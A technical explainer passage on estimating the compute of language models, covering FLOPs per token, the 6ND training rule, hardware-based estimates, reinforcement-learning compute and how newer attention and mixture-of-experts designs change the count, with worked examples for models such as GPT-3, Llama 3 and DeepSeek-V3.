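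| Reply length | Parameter term | Context term | Context ÷ parameter, d = 12,288 | Context ÷ parameter, d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.56 × 10^14 | 1.24 × 10^13 | 3.5% | 21% |
| 8,192 | 2.85 × 10^15 | 2.37 × 10^14 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 32,768 | 1.14 × 10^16 | 2.85 × 10^15 | 25% | 150% |
| 131,072 | 4.56 × 10^16 | 4.18 × 10^16 | 92% | 550% |

The longest reply has 128 times as many tokens as the shortest and takes 237 times as many FLOPs. Replies this long are no longer unusual. Singh notes that models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are pushing contexts from about a thousand tokens towards 100,000 to a million.

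*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives nearly the same sum for "thinking" tokens, but counts a multiply and an add as one operation, so its figures need doubling. It also counts attention between all pairs of prompt tokens, but only attention to earlier tokens when text is generated. Its formulas therefore give twice as many attention FLOPs for reading a long text as for writing one of the same length from scratch, and nearly all of that difference comes from this counting method.

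*MAPLE* (2025), a paper on prompts that contain many examples, compares generation with and without stored keys and values. For the prompt of 2,048 tokens and a reply of 32,768, reprocessing the whole text for every new token would run about 604 million tokens through the weights, roughly 17,000 times the 34,815 needed with stored keys and values.

Storing keys and values saves arithmetic but uses memory. Singh puts the stored keys and values for one 128,000-token sequence in Llama-3-70B at 42 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them for every new token. *Kinetics* (2025) therefore uses "eFLOPs", which convert memory traffic into an equivalent amount of arithmetic. By this measure, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as many eFLOPs as the parameters once a reply exceeds 4,096 tokens. In a plain FLOP count, the context term is only 17% of the parameter term for a 4,096-token reply with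 no prompt at a width of 2,048. The two results are compatible, but an eFLOP figure can't be used in place of a FLOP count.

### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

Models with the same number of parameters can need different numbers of FLOPs. With N fixed, the layer count is N/(12d²), and the context term under full counting becomes

4Lnd = nN/(3d).

Halving the width and quadrupling the layer count leaves N unchanged but doubles the context term. Computing the output scores takes 2dV FLOPs per token, which grows with width, so very wide models also need more FLOPs per token. For a fixed N, the sum of the context term and the output term is lowest at d = √(nN/(6V)), or √(nN/(12V)) under causal counting.

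Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained models of many shapes to test CompleteP, a set of rules for adjusting training settings as a model becomes wider or deeper. They fixed the parameter count, excluding embeddings, at about 50 million, 300 million or 1.5 billion and used sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, including embeddings, so wider models received more data. Comparing the shapes therefore requires dividing each model's total training FLOPs by its number of training tokens.

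The table does this for the 1.5-billion group. The last two columns are calculated with full counting, and their values are three times the forward figures because they cover training.

| Width | Layers | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | FLOPs per token | Context term | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 832 | 179 | 31.4 billion | 4.10 × 10^20 | 1.31 × 10^10 | 3.7 × 10^9 | 0.3 × 10^9 |
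| 1,152 | 94 | 32.3 billion | 3.96 × 10^20 | 1.23 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 0.3 × 10^9 |
| 1,536 | 53 | 33.1 billion | 3.91 × 10^20 | 1.18 × 10^10 | 2.0 × 10^9 | 0.5 × 10^9 |
| 1,984 | 32 | 34.2 billion | 3.99 × 10^20 | 1.17 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 0.6 × 10^9 |
| 2,624 | 18 | 35.0 billion | 4.00 × 10^20 | 1.14 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 0.8 × 10^9 |
| 3,520 | 10 | 36.8 billion | 4.26 × 10^20 | 1.16 × 10^10 | 0.9 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
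| 4,544 | 6 | 38.9 billion | 4.62 × 10^20 | 1.19 × 10^10 | 0.7 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^9 |

The deepest model takes 14% more FLOPs per token than the model of width 2,624, although their parameter counts differ by less than 0.1%. Dey and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to attention and embedding FLOPs, and the last two columns support this.

The formula predicts that FLOPs are lowest at a width of about 3,200, somewhat above the 2,624 in the table. One likely reason is that Dey and colleagues used a more detailed count, which exceeds the formula's by an amount that grows with width. Their count would do this if it treated the embedding lookup as a matrix multiplication. Adding the lookup to the formula in the same way would lower the predicted width to about 2,500.

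In the 50-million group, the output scores take a larger share of the FLOPs. The widest model has two layers of width 1,408 and takes about 40% more FLOPs per token than the shape that needs the fewest. Its output scores take more FLOPs than all the weights in its layers.

The extra FLOPs of a deep, narrow model don't necessarily improve it. With CompleteP, the 179-layer model used 3% more total training compute than the 32-layer model but had a higher final prediction error (2.330 versus 2.286).

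Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, with shapes from 6 layers of width 4,288 to 207 layers of width 768. Their compute estimate depends only on N, so it does not include the effect of shape on the context term. At 1,024 tokens with causal counting, that term adds 2% to the parameter term for the widest model and 11% for the deepest.

The effect of depth is much larger at long contexts. In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a model with 12 layers instead of the conventional 24 and nearly the same number of parameters, 906 million. They used the freed parameters for wider vectors between layers and a different feed-forward block, and kept the combined width of the attention heads at 1,536. Training FLOPs fell by only 2.4%, but for a token generated at position 65,536, halving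 the layer count halves the context term from 9.7 × 10^9 to 4.8 × 10^9 FLOPs. If we include the parameter term and leave out the output scores, the new model needs about 42% fewer FLOPs for that token.

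## From one forward pass to a whole training run

In training, a backward pass follows each forward pass and computes a gradient for every weight. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction error changes as that weight changes. An update step then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The backward pass accounts for nearly all the arithmetic that training adds to the forward pass.

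### One weight matrix, forwards and backwards

In the forward pass, the model multiplies an n-by-k input matrix X by a k-by-p weight matrix W to get an n-by-p output matrix. This takes 2nkp FLOPs.

The backward pass works from the last layer to the first. By the time it reaches W, it has already computed G, an n-by-p matrix containing the gradient of every output. It uses G twice. Multiplying the inputs by G gives the gradients of the weights, which the update step uses. Multiplying G by the weights gives the gradients of the inputs, which serve as G for the preceding matrix.

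| Step | Matrices multiplied | Result | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | X (n × k) by W (k × p) | outputs, n × p | 2nkp |
| Backward, for the weights | X turned on its side (k × n) by G (n × p) | weight gradients, k × p | 2nkp |
| Backward, for the inputs | G (n × p) by W turned on its side (p × k) | input gradients, n × k | 2nkp |

All three multiplications involve the same three dimensions, so they take the same number of FLOPs. The total is 6nkp for n tokens and kp weights, or six FLOPs per weight per token. A model with N such weights therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per training token, and training on D tokens takes

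C ≈ 6ND.

The context term also triples in training. Comparing queries with keys uses no stored weights, but the queries and keys were both computed using weights earlier in the layer, so the backward pass needs gradients for both. The same holds for the weighted sum of values. The context term is therefore 6Lnd FLOPs per token under causal counting and 12Lnd under full counting.

Epoch AI lists exceptions to the 2:1 ratio between backward and forward passes. For the first layer of a network, the ratio can be 1:1, because the inputs are fixed data such as pixels and need no gradients. This doesn't apply to the first layer of a language model, whose inputs come from an embedding matrix that training also adjusts. With very small batches, the ratio can reach 3:1, because Epoch AI counts the weight update as part of the backward pass. The simplest update takes two FLOPs per weight, once per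 batch. If a batch held a single token, the backward pass and update would take 4N + 2N FLOPs, three times the 2N of the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of 524,288 tokens, where such an update would add less than a millionth to the total FLOPs.

Epoch AI also tried to measure the ratio, but the tool it used to count backward-pass FLOPs overcounted some operations and missed others. After correcting these errors, Epoch AI concluded that 2:1 was very likely right for its setup.

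Training takes fewer FLOPs per weight when a developer keeps some weights fixed. Gradients still have to pass back through a frozen matrix to earlier layers, but the matrix doesn't need gradients for its own weights, so it takes four FLOPs per weight per token instead of six. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small added matrices and freezes the original ones, so putting only the trainable parameters into 6ND would miss most of the computation.

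### Applying the rule to GPT-3

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens. With the rounded size of 175 billion parameters, the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 3,640 PF-days. It applies the same rule to a less rounded parameter count, 174.6 billion, so the match doesn't test the rule. The operation-by-operation count of GPT-3's forward pass is a better comparison. Tripling that count and multiplying by 300 billion tokens gives 3.19 × 10^23 FLOPs with causal counting and 3.23 × 10^23 with full counting. The rule is 1% to 2% too low for this model.

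N has to be the number of weights that each token is multiplied by. The GPT-3 paper uses three FLOPs per parameter per token for Google's T5 instead of six, because T5 has one half for reading an input and another for writing an output, and each token passes through only one half. Similarly, for mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of active parameters rather than the total.

D has to include repeated tokens. Kaplan and colleagues write the rule as 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens per batch and S is the number of training steps. Their standard run processed 131 billion tokens over 250,000 steps, but their dataset contained only 22.9 billion. The model went through the data almost six times, so using the dataset's size as D would underestimate the compute by the same factor.

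### How accurate is 6ND?

Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with their more detailed formula on six models. The detailed count was 3% to 10% higher for the five smaller models and 1% lower for the largest, which had 6.8 billion parameters. They concluded that the differences were very small.

These ratios don't match the description in their appendix, which lists the embedding lookup (treated as a matrix multiplication) and the output scores among the operations counted. The table below recalculates the ratios from the published shapes, using the appendix's formulas, a vocabulary of 32,000 and an assumed context length of 2,048 tokens.

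The recalculation also needs exact parameter counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues list for their 50 models don't fit the standard formula, which has four attention matrices per layer. With five matrices, the formula matches 44 of the 50. For the six models here, the five-matrix version gives N = 13Ld² + Vd.

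| Parameters | Layers | Width | Published ratio | Recalculated, layers only | Recalculated, with lookup and output scores | 6ND plus causal context term, divided by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 10 | 640 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.58 | 1.18 |
| 305 million | 20 | 1,024 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 552 million | 24 | 1,280 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 billion | 26 | 1,792 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
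| 1.6 billion | 28 | 2,048 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 6.8 billion | 40 | 3,584 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

All six published ratios match a count that leaves out both the lookup and the output scores, rather than the count described in the appendix, which for the smallest model would be 58% above 6ND. Using that model's printed, rounded size of 73 million instead of its exact size changes the ratio only slightly, to 1.04. The published table most likely covers only the layers.

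The published ratios also make the rule look more accurate than it is, because two errors nearly cancel. In the smallest model, 2N omits the 53.0 million FLOPs per token that attention scores, weighted sums and softmax take in the forward pass. But N includes the embedding matrix and the fifth attention matrix, which add 49.2 million FLOPs to 2N and none to the detailed count. The two counts therefore differ by only 3.9 million FLOPs, or 3%. In the largest model, the fifth matrix alone adds 7.6% to 2N, enough to push the ratio below 1.

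The last column gives a better estimate of the error, assuming that each weight in N is used in one multiply-add per token and that the model reuses its embedding matrix for the output scores. Under these assumptions, 6ND omits only the context term and small operations such as softmax. At 2,048 tokens, the causal context term adds 18% for the smallest model and 4% for the largest.

Larger discrepancies also appear in published totals. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 5.04 × 10^23 FLOPs. The Gopher paper put the total at 6.31 × 10^23, which is 25% above 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues use 5.76 × 10^23, based on what they call a slightly more accurate calculation, which is still 14% above 6ND. Their formula doesn't easily explain the remaining gap, because it already gives less than 6ND at 6.8 billion parameters.

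### Estimating compute from the hardware

The second way to estimate training compute starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. This method needs no information about the model, so it is useful when a developer discloses its hardware but not the number of parameters or tokens.

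For example, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* reports a measured speed of 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip for a model of GPT-3's size on 1,024 NVIDIA A100s, and estimates that full training would take 34 days. Multiplying the speed per chip by the number of chips and the training time gives 4.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. This is a third more than 6ND because the software repeats the forward pass during the backward pass, which adds 2N FLOPs per token and brings the total to 8ND. The paper calculated the 34 days from a FLOP count, so the exact match with 8ND follows from the arithmetic.

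Llama 3 405B allows a more independent comparison. Meta trained this model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

Meta reported 30.84 million hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, which have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. At full speed, they would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOPs in that time. Meta also reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the configuration, so the hardware estimate is 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOPs.

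The hardware estimate is 10% to 25% higher than 6ND, partly because 6ND omits the context term. With 126 layers of width 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, causal attention adds about 4%, for a total of 3.95 × 10^25 FLOPs. Failures and restarts probably explain much of the rest, because they add chip-hours, while the utilisation figures describe only normal running. The hardware estimate would equal 6ND if average utilisation were 34.5%.

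### Why the two methods disagree

Recomputing activations can raise the hardware figure by up to a third. Activations are the inputs X to every weight matrix, and the backward pass needs them to compute weight gradients. For one 2,048-token sequence in GPT-3, storing the inputs to the layers' weight matrices takes about 34 gigabytes at two bytes per number. To save memory, many developers discard some or all of the activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform about 8N FLOPs per token, but the resulting model is the same.

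Some utilisation figures include this repeated work, but "model FLOPs utilisation" counts only the arithmetic that the method requires. In the Megatron-LM example, 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s is 45% of the A100's peak, or 34% after subtracting the repeated forward pass. Multiplying chip time by peak speed and by 45% estimates the operations performed, while using 34% instead gives a figure comparable with 6ND.

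The peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit matrix multiplication and half that for TF32, a format for multiplying 32-bit numbers at reduced precision. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of emissions from AI training, lists the higher number under TF32. NVIDIA gives that rating for TF32 only with sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero. Using the higher number for an ordinary TF32 run would double the compute estimate at the same assumed utilisation.

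Idle time is harder to correct for from outside the company. Wang and colleagues multiply the calculated training time by a factor of at least 1 to allow for restarts, debugging and warm-up. An estimate that starts from total chip time must divide by such a factor instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for pre-training on NVIDIA B300 chips in steady operation, but an average of only 18% when the slow steps after restarts are included. Applying the 21% figure to all of that time would overstate the compute by about 17%.

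The following table compares utilisation figures, with the Megatron-LM percentages calculated from its measured speed.

| Run | Chip | Assumed peak, FLOP/s | Utilisation | Repeated forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-sized model, Megatron-LM | A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 45% | counted |
| The same run | A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 34% | not counted |
| Llama 3 405B | H100 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 38–43% | not counted |
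| Beam, steady operation | B300 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 21% | not counted |
| Beam, with restart warm-up | B300 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 18% | not counted |

In Epoch AI's tests, most architectures had utilisation between 30% and 75%. Assuming 40% for Beam would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two. When the parameters and training tokens are known, 6ND with a context term is usually more reliable than the hardware method, which then serves as a check for large mistakes.

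### Reinforcement learning

The 6ND rule assumes that the training text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at a problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method after pre-training to improve reasoning, for example on mathematics problems whose answers software can check.

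Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs. Training on it takes another 6N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds up these two parts for each round of training:

C = 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on).

If the model trains once on everything it writes, the total is 8N FLOPs per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the forward pass appears twice because one program generates the text and a separate training program processes it again before computing gradients. The paper's example uses a 7-billion-parameter model, with seven rollouts and one expert solution per problem. The rollouts take 8.62 × 10^14 FLOPs. The expert solution takes 1.76 × 10^14 because the model only trains on it.

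Some methods add more forward passes. A common one compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen earlier copy, to keep training from changing the model too much. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which describes experiments with small chess-playing Transformers, counts another 2N for this copy, bringing the total to 10N per rollout token, prompts included.

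Discarding rollouts raises the compute per token used for training. If the model trains on a fraction f of the tokens it generates, each of those tokens takes 6N + 2N/f FLOPs, without a frozen copy:

| Fraction of generated tokens used | FLOPs per token trained on | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8N | 25% |
| 1/2 | 10N | 40% |
| 1/4 | 14N | 57% |
| 1/8 | 22N | 73% |

If a model trains on less than a third of the tokens it generates, generation takes more than half the compute. An estimate based only on training tokens would leave that compute out.

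Scoring can also take a lot of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the total into generation, updates and scoring. Simple rules for checking answers use almost no compute. But if a model with 7 billion parameters scores the output of one with 3 billion, each token takes 6 billion FLOPs to generate and 14 billion to score. Updating all the smaller model's weights takes another 18 billion, which is 47% of the total, compared with 75% when scoring compute is negligible. With LoRA, at four FLOPs per frozen weight, updates would take about 38% of the total with the scoring model and 67% without it.

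Wilhelm and Kao used LoRA with models of roughly these sizes. In the runs with the best training scores, updates took about 44% of the compute with the larger scoring model and 72% with rule-based scoring. They warn against concluding that training with the larger scoring model needs less learning, since scoring takes up part of a fixed budget.

These formulas leave out the context term, which can exceed the parameter term when a narrow model generates long chains of reasoning. Under causal counting, the context term adds the same percentage to generation FLOPs as to training FLOPs.

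The hardware method also becomes less reliable, because generation often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Suppose generation runs at 5% utilisation and training at 40%. With 2N FLOPs for generation and 6N for training, generation accounts for 25% of the FLOPs but 73% of the chip time. Assuming 40% utilisation for all the chip time would make the estimate almost three times too high.

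### How much compute comes after pre-training?

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the stages of training in one formula:

C = 6N(T_pre + T_mid) + 8N × T_rollout + 6N × T_mix.

T_pre and T_mid are the numbers of tokens processed in pre-training and in mid-training, a second stage before reinforcement learning. T_rollout is the number of tokens the model generates and also trains on, and T_mix is the number of additional training tokens that it doesn't have to generate. Whether all these stages count towards a legal threshold depends on the law.

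Developers rarely publish enough information to fill in such a formula. One exception is OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *mSFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with several datasets, calculates the compute for each stage from the published token counts:

| OLMo 2 model | Pre-training FLOPs | Post-training FLOPs | Post-training share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.64 × 10^23 | 8.83 × 10^20 | 0.52% |
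| 13 billion parameters | 3.90 × 10^23 | 1.64 × 10^21 | 0.37% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.16 × 10^24 | 4.07 × 10^21 | 0.32% |

The totals behind the percentages include mid-training. Post-training here covers fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with its rollouts. Fine-tuning on example answers makes up about 3% of post-training. For the largest model, all of post-training took as many FLOPs as generating and training on about 16 billion tokens, compared with the 6.6 trillion tokens of pre-training and mid-training.

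These shares are probably too low for recent reasoning models. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that the post-training budget for its V3.2 model exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. At 8N per rollout token, reinforcement learning reaches 10% of pre-training compute when there are 7.5% as many rollout tokens as pre-training tokens. For a model pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 405B was, that would be about 1.2 trillion rollout tokens, and the two stages would take equal compute at 11.7 trillion.

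The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest one reason for the share to rise. As the total budget grew, the best results came from spending a smaller fraction on pre-training and more on reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning brought little improvement when it started from a weakly pre-trained model. The largest chess model had about a billion parameters, and according to the paper, the trend may differ at larger scales.

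## How newer architectures change the count

Few large language models of 2026 still use the standard layer, which takes 24d² + 4nd FLOPs per token under full counting. Newer designs change how many weights each token is multiplied by, which sets the parameter term (24d²), and how many positions it attends to, which sets the context term (4nd).

The table gives forward FLOPs per token in one layer, with full counting. Here h is the number of query heads, p is the length of each head's vectors, and f is the width of the feed-forward block.

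| Change | Term it alters | Standard layer | Changed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention with g key-value heads | parameter | 8d² | 4d²(1 + g/h) |
| Gated feed-forward block | parameter | 4df | 6df |
| Mixture of E experts of width e; each token uses k of them plus s shared ones | parameter | 4df | 6de(k + s) + 2dE |
| Latent attention with r extra numbers per key | both | 8d² and 4nd | 2 per weight in its matrices, and 2nh(2p + r) |
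| Sliding window of w tokens | context | 4nd | 4wd |
| Sparse attention to m selected positions | context | 4nd | 4md + selection |
| Linear or recurrent layer | context | 4nd | about 4pd to 6pd |

Except for latent attention, these formulas hold only when the heads' combined length, hp, equals the width d. Otherwise, hp replaces d in the context term. Liao and colleagues therefore use separate terms for hp and d in their FLOP formula.

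### Grouped-query attention and gated feed-forward blocks

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the key and value projections and the memory needed to store keys and values. The context term stays the same because every query head still computes its own scores and weighted sum.

A gated feed-forward block widens each vector with two separate matrices instead of one. It applies the activation function to one result, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and narrows the product with a third matrix. The three matrices, each of size d × f, take 6df FLOPs per token, compared with 4df for the two matrices in a standard block. Some designs compensate by reducing f. At f = 8d/3, the gated block takes 16d² FLOPs per token, the same as a standard block with f = 4d.

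Llama 3 405B uses both changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 126 layers of width 16,384, a feed-forward width of 53,248, 128 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a vocabulary of 128,000. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the head length as 128, so the keys have 1,024 numbers in total across the 8 heads.

| Weights | Calculation | One layer | 126 layers |
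|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output projections | 2 × 16,384² | 536.9 million | 67.6 billion |
| Key and value projections | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 33.6 million | 4.2 billion |
| Gated feed-forward block | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2,617.2 million | 329.8 billion |
| All layers | | 3,187.7 million | 401.6 billion |
| Embedding and output matrices | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | | 4.2 billion |
| Total | | | 405.8 billion |

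The standard formula, 12Ld², leaves out embeddings but coincidentally gives about the right total for this model, 405.9 billion weights. Grouped-query attention removes 1.875d² weights per layer and the wider, gated feed-forward block adds 1.75d², so a layer has 11.875d² weights instead of 12d². The embedding and output matrices add about as many weights as the formula overcounts in the layers.

The layers' parameter term is 2 × 401.6 billion, or 8.03 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. The context term is 4Lnd:

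| Sequence length | Context term per token, full | Share of parameter term, full | Share, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.8 × 10^10 | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| 131,072 | 1.08 × 10^12 | 135% | 67% |

Meta trained the model at both lengths. With causal counting, a token in a long sequence takes about 1.6 times as many FLOPs as a token in a short one.

Even the causal figures are upper bounds for Llama 3, because its training sequences can contain several documents and Meta used a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents. If a sequence of 8,192 tokens held four documents of 2,048 tokens each, the causal context term would fall from 4.2% to about 1% of the parameter term.

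### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the token passes only through those with the highest scores. Some designs add shared experts that process every token. The unselected experts' weights take up memory but aren't used in the forward or backward pass for that token, so N in 6ND is the number of active parameters.

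*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model of 61 layers with width 7,168. The first three layers have ordinary gated feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, all of width 2,048, and every token uses eight routed experts and the shared one. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the weights in each part, which gives both totals:

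| Part of the model | Stored weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks, first 3 layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Experts, 58 layers | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Embedding matrix | 0.9 billion | none (lookup) |
| Output matrix | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
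| Total | 671.0 billion | 36.6 billion |

These totals agree with DeepSeek's published figures of 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

With the total parameter count instead, it would give

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOPs.

The wrong choice of N multiplies the estimate by 18 and moves it from below 10^25 to well above.

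The hardware method shows that only the lower figure is possible. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on NVIDIA H800 chips, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOPs in that time. DeepSeek also used an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed, but that would raise the limit only to 1.9 × 10^25, less than a third of the figure based on total parameters.

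The weight update does involve all 671 billion weights, but it is negligible because most batches contained about 63 million tokens.

DeepSeek trained an extra module, which can be discarded after training, to predict one token further ahead. Neither the 3.3 × 10^24 estimate nor the 671 billion weights in the table include it. If the module consists of one more mixture-of-experts layer and another use of the output matrix, it adds about 4% to the estimate.

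The router adds little compute in DeepSeek-V3. It uses 1.8 million weights per layer to score 256 experts, while the experts a token uses have 396 million. But the router scores every expert, so its compute grows with E even when k stays fixed. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* tests designs with more than a million tiny experts. At DeepSeek-V3's width, an ordinary router for a million experts would need 7.2 billion weights per layer, 18 times as many as the active experts have. The paper's router avoids this by first picking a shortlist and scoring only the experts on it.

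### Latent attention

DeepSeek-V3 also changes attention by compressing each token's vector to 512 numbers, then expanding them into keys and values for all 128 heads. Queries pass through a similar bottleneck of 1,536 numbers. Each key also includes 64 numbers that encode the token's position and are shared by all heads. During generation, the model stores only 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention with the same heads.

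The bottlenecks reduce the parameter term. The attention matrices hold 187 million weights per layer, while four ordinary projections for 128 heads of length 128 would hold 470 million.

DeepSeek-V3's attention design makes the context term larger. Each of the 128 heads in a layer compares vectors of 128 + 64 = 192 numbers and sums values of 128 numbers, so the layer takes 2 × 128 × (192 + 128) = 81,920 FLOPs per token and attended position. The standard 4d would give 28,672, because the heads' combined length is more than twice the model's width. At the 4,096-token sequences used in pre-training, the context term adds 14% to the parameter term with causal counting and 28% with full counting. With causal counting, the estimate for pre-training rises to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs.

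DeepSeek then extended the context length in two phases of 1,000 steps each, with sequences of 32K and 128K tokens. The batch sizes imply about 63 billion tokens per phase. Together, the phases increased training tokens, and therefore compute under 6ND, by 0.85%. Including the causal context term, which is 4.5 times the parameter term at 128K tokens, raises the compute increase to 2.8%. The phases used 4.5% as many chip-hours as pre-training.

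In generation, the FLOPs also depend on the software. A program can fold the expansion matrices into the queries and outputs and work directly on the 576 stored numbers. Each head then takes 2 × (576 + 512) = 2,176 FLOPs per stored position instead of 640, but the program doesn't have to rebuild all earlier keys and values for every new token.

### Attending to fewer positions

With a sliding window, a token attends only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. The context term is 4wd for every token with a full window, and it stops growing with n. Causal counting doesn't halve this figure when the sequence is much longer than the window, because nearly all tokens attend to a full window.

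Many models combine sliding-window attention with full attention. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with one full-attention layer for every three sliding-window layers. As the context length grows, the model's context term approaches a quarter of what it would be with full attention in every layer. With a hypothetical window of 4,096 tokens and a sequence of 131,072, the fraction would be 30% under causal counting.

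With sparse attention, a token can attend to distant positions, but only to some of them. Selecting those positions also takes compute, and the amount often still depends on n. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two types of layer. The first type merges every few tokens into one compressed entry, and each query attends to only the highest-scoring entries. An indexer computes the scores by comparing short query vectors with short compressed keys. If the indexer has h′ heads of length p′ and each entry covers c tokens, the scoring takes about 2h′p′n/c FLOPs per token. That is much less than full attention takes, but it grows in proportion to n. The second type merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to all of the entries. Both types also attend to a short window of recent tokens.

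*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the numbers for the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 layers that read entries covering 128 tokens each. At about a million tokens (2^20), a query attends to 640 entries in each layer of the first kind and 8,320 in each of the second, including a window of 128. The average over the 41 layers is about 4,400, or 0.4% of the positions that full attention would use. These counts exclude the indexer's work.

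The same paper tested a method in which the model declares the parts of its context it needs, so that the indexer can skip the rest. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this reduced the average number of positions scanned per generation step, but the total rose by 28% because the model took 2.78 times as many steps.

DeepSeek reports that at a context length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many FLOPs per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. The figure is in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which weight each operation by its number format. V4's indexer runs in a 4-bit format, so a plain count, in which every operation counts as one, could give a different percentage.

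### Linear and recurrent layers

Linear attention replaces the list of earlier keys and values with a p-by-p matrix in each head, called the state, that summarises them, where p is the head length. For each token, the layer adds the product of the token's key and value to the state, which takes 2p² FLOPs, and multiplies the query by the state, which takes another 2p². Over all h heads, this comes to 4hp² = 4pd FLOPs, which is the standard context term with p in place of n. With heads of length 128, this term is the same as for standard attention over 128 positions, however long the text is.

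In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-style Transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent design from the same research group. They rejected 6ND for the comparison because, for the same N and D, it would assign both designs the same compute at any context length. They say the rule covers only the feed-forward network, which is an overstatement because N also includes the attention projections. They are right that it omits the attention compute that depends on context length.

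Their method counts every operation in both models under the same conventions, including the small ones. Each exponential or other elementary function counts as one FLOP, normalisation as three per number, and softmax as five per attention score. For training, the method halves the attention count to account for causal masking.

In both designs, the matrices outside the sequence-mixing step take the usual two FLOPs per weight. An xLSTM layer also has an output-gate matrix, which the count includes.

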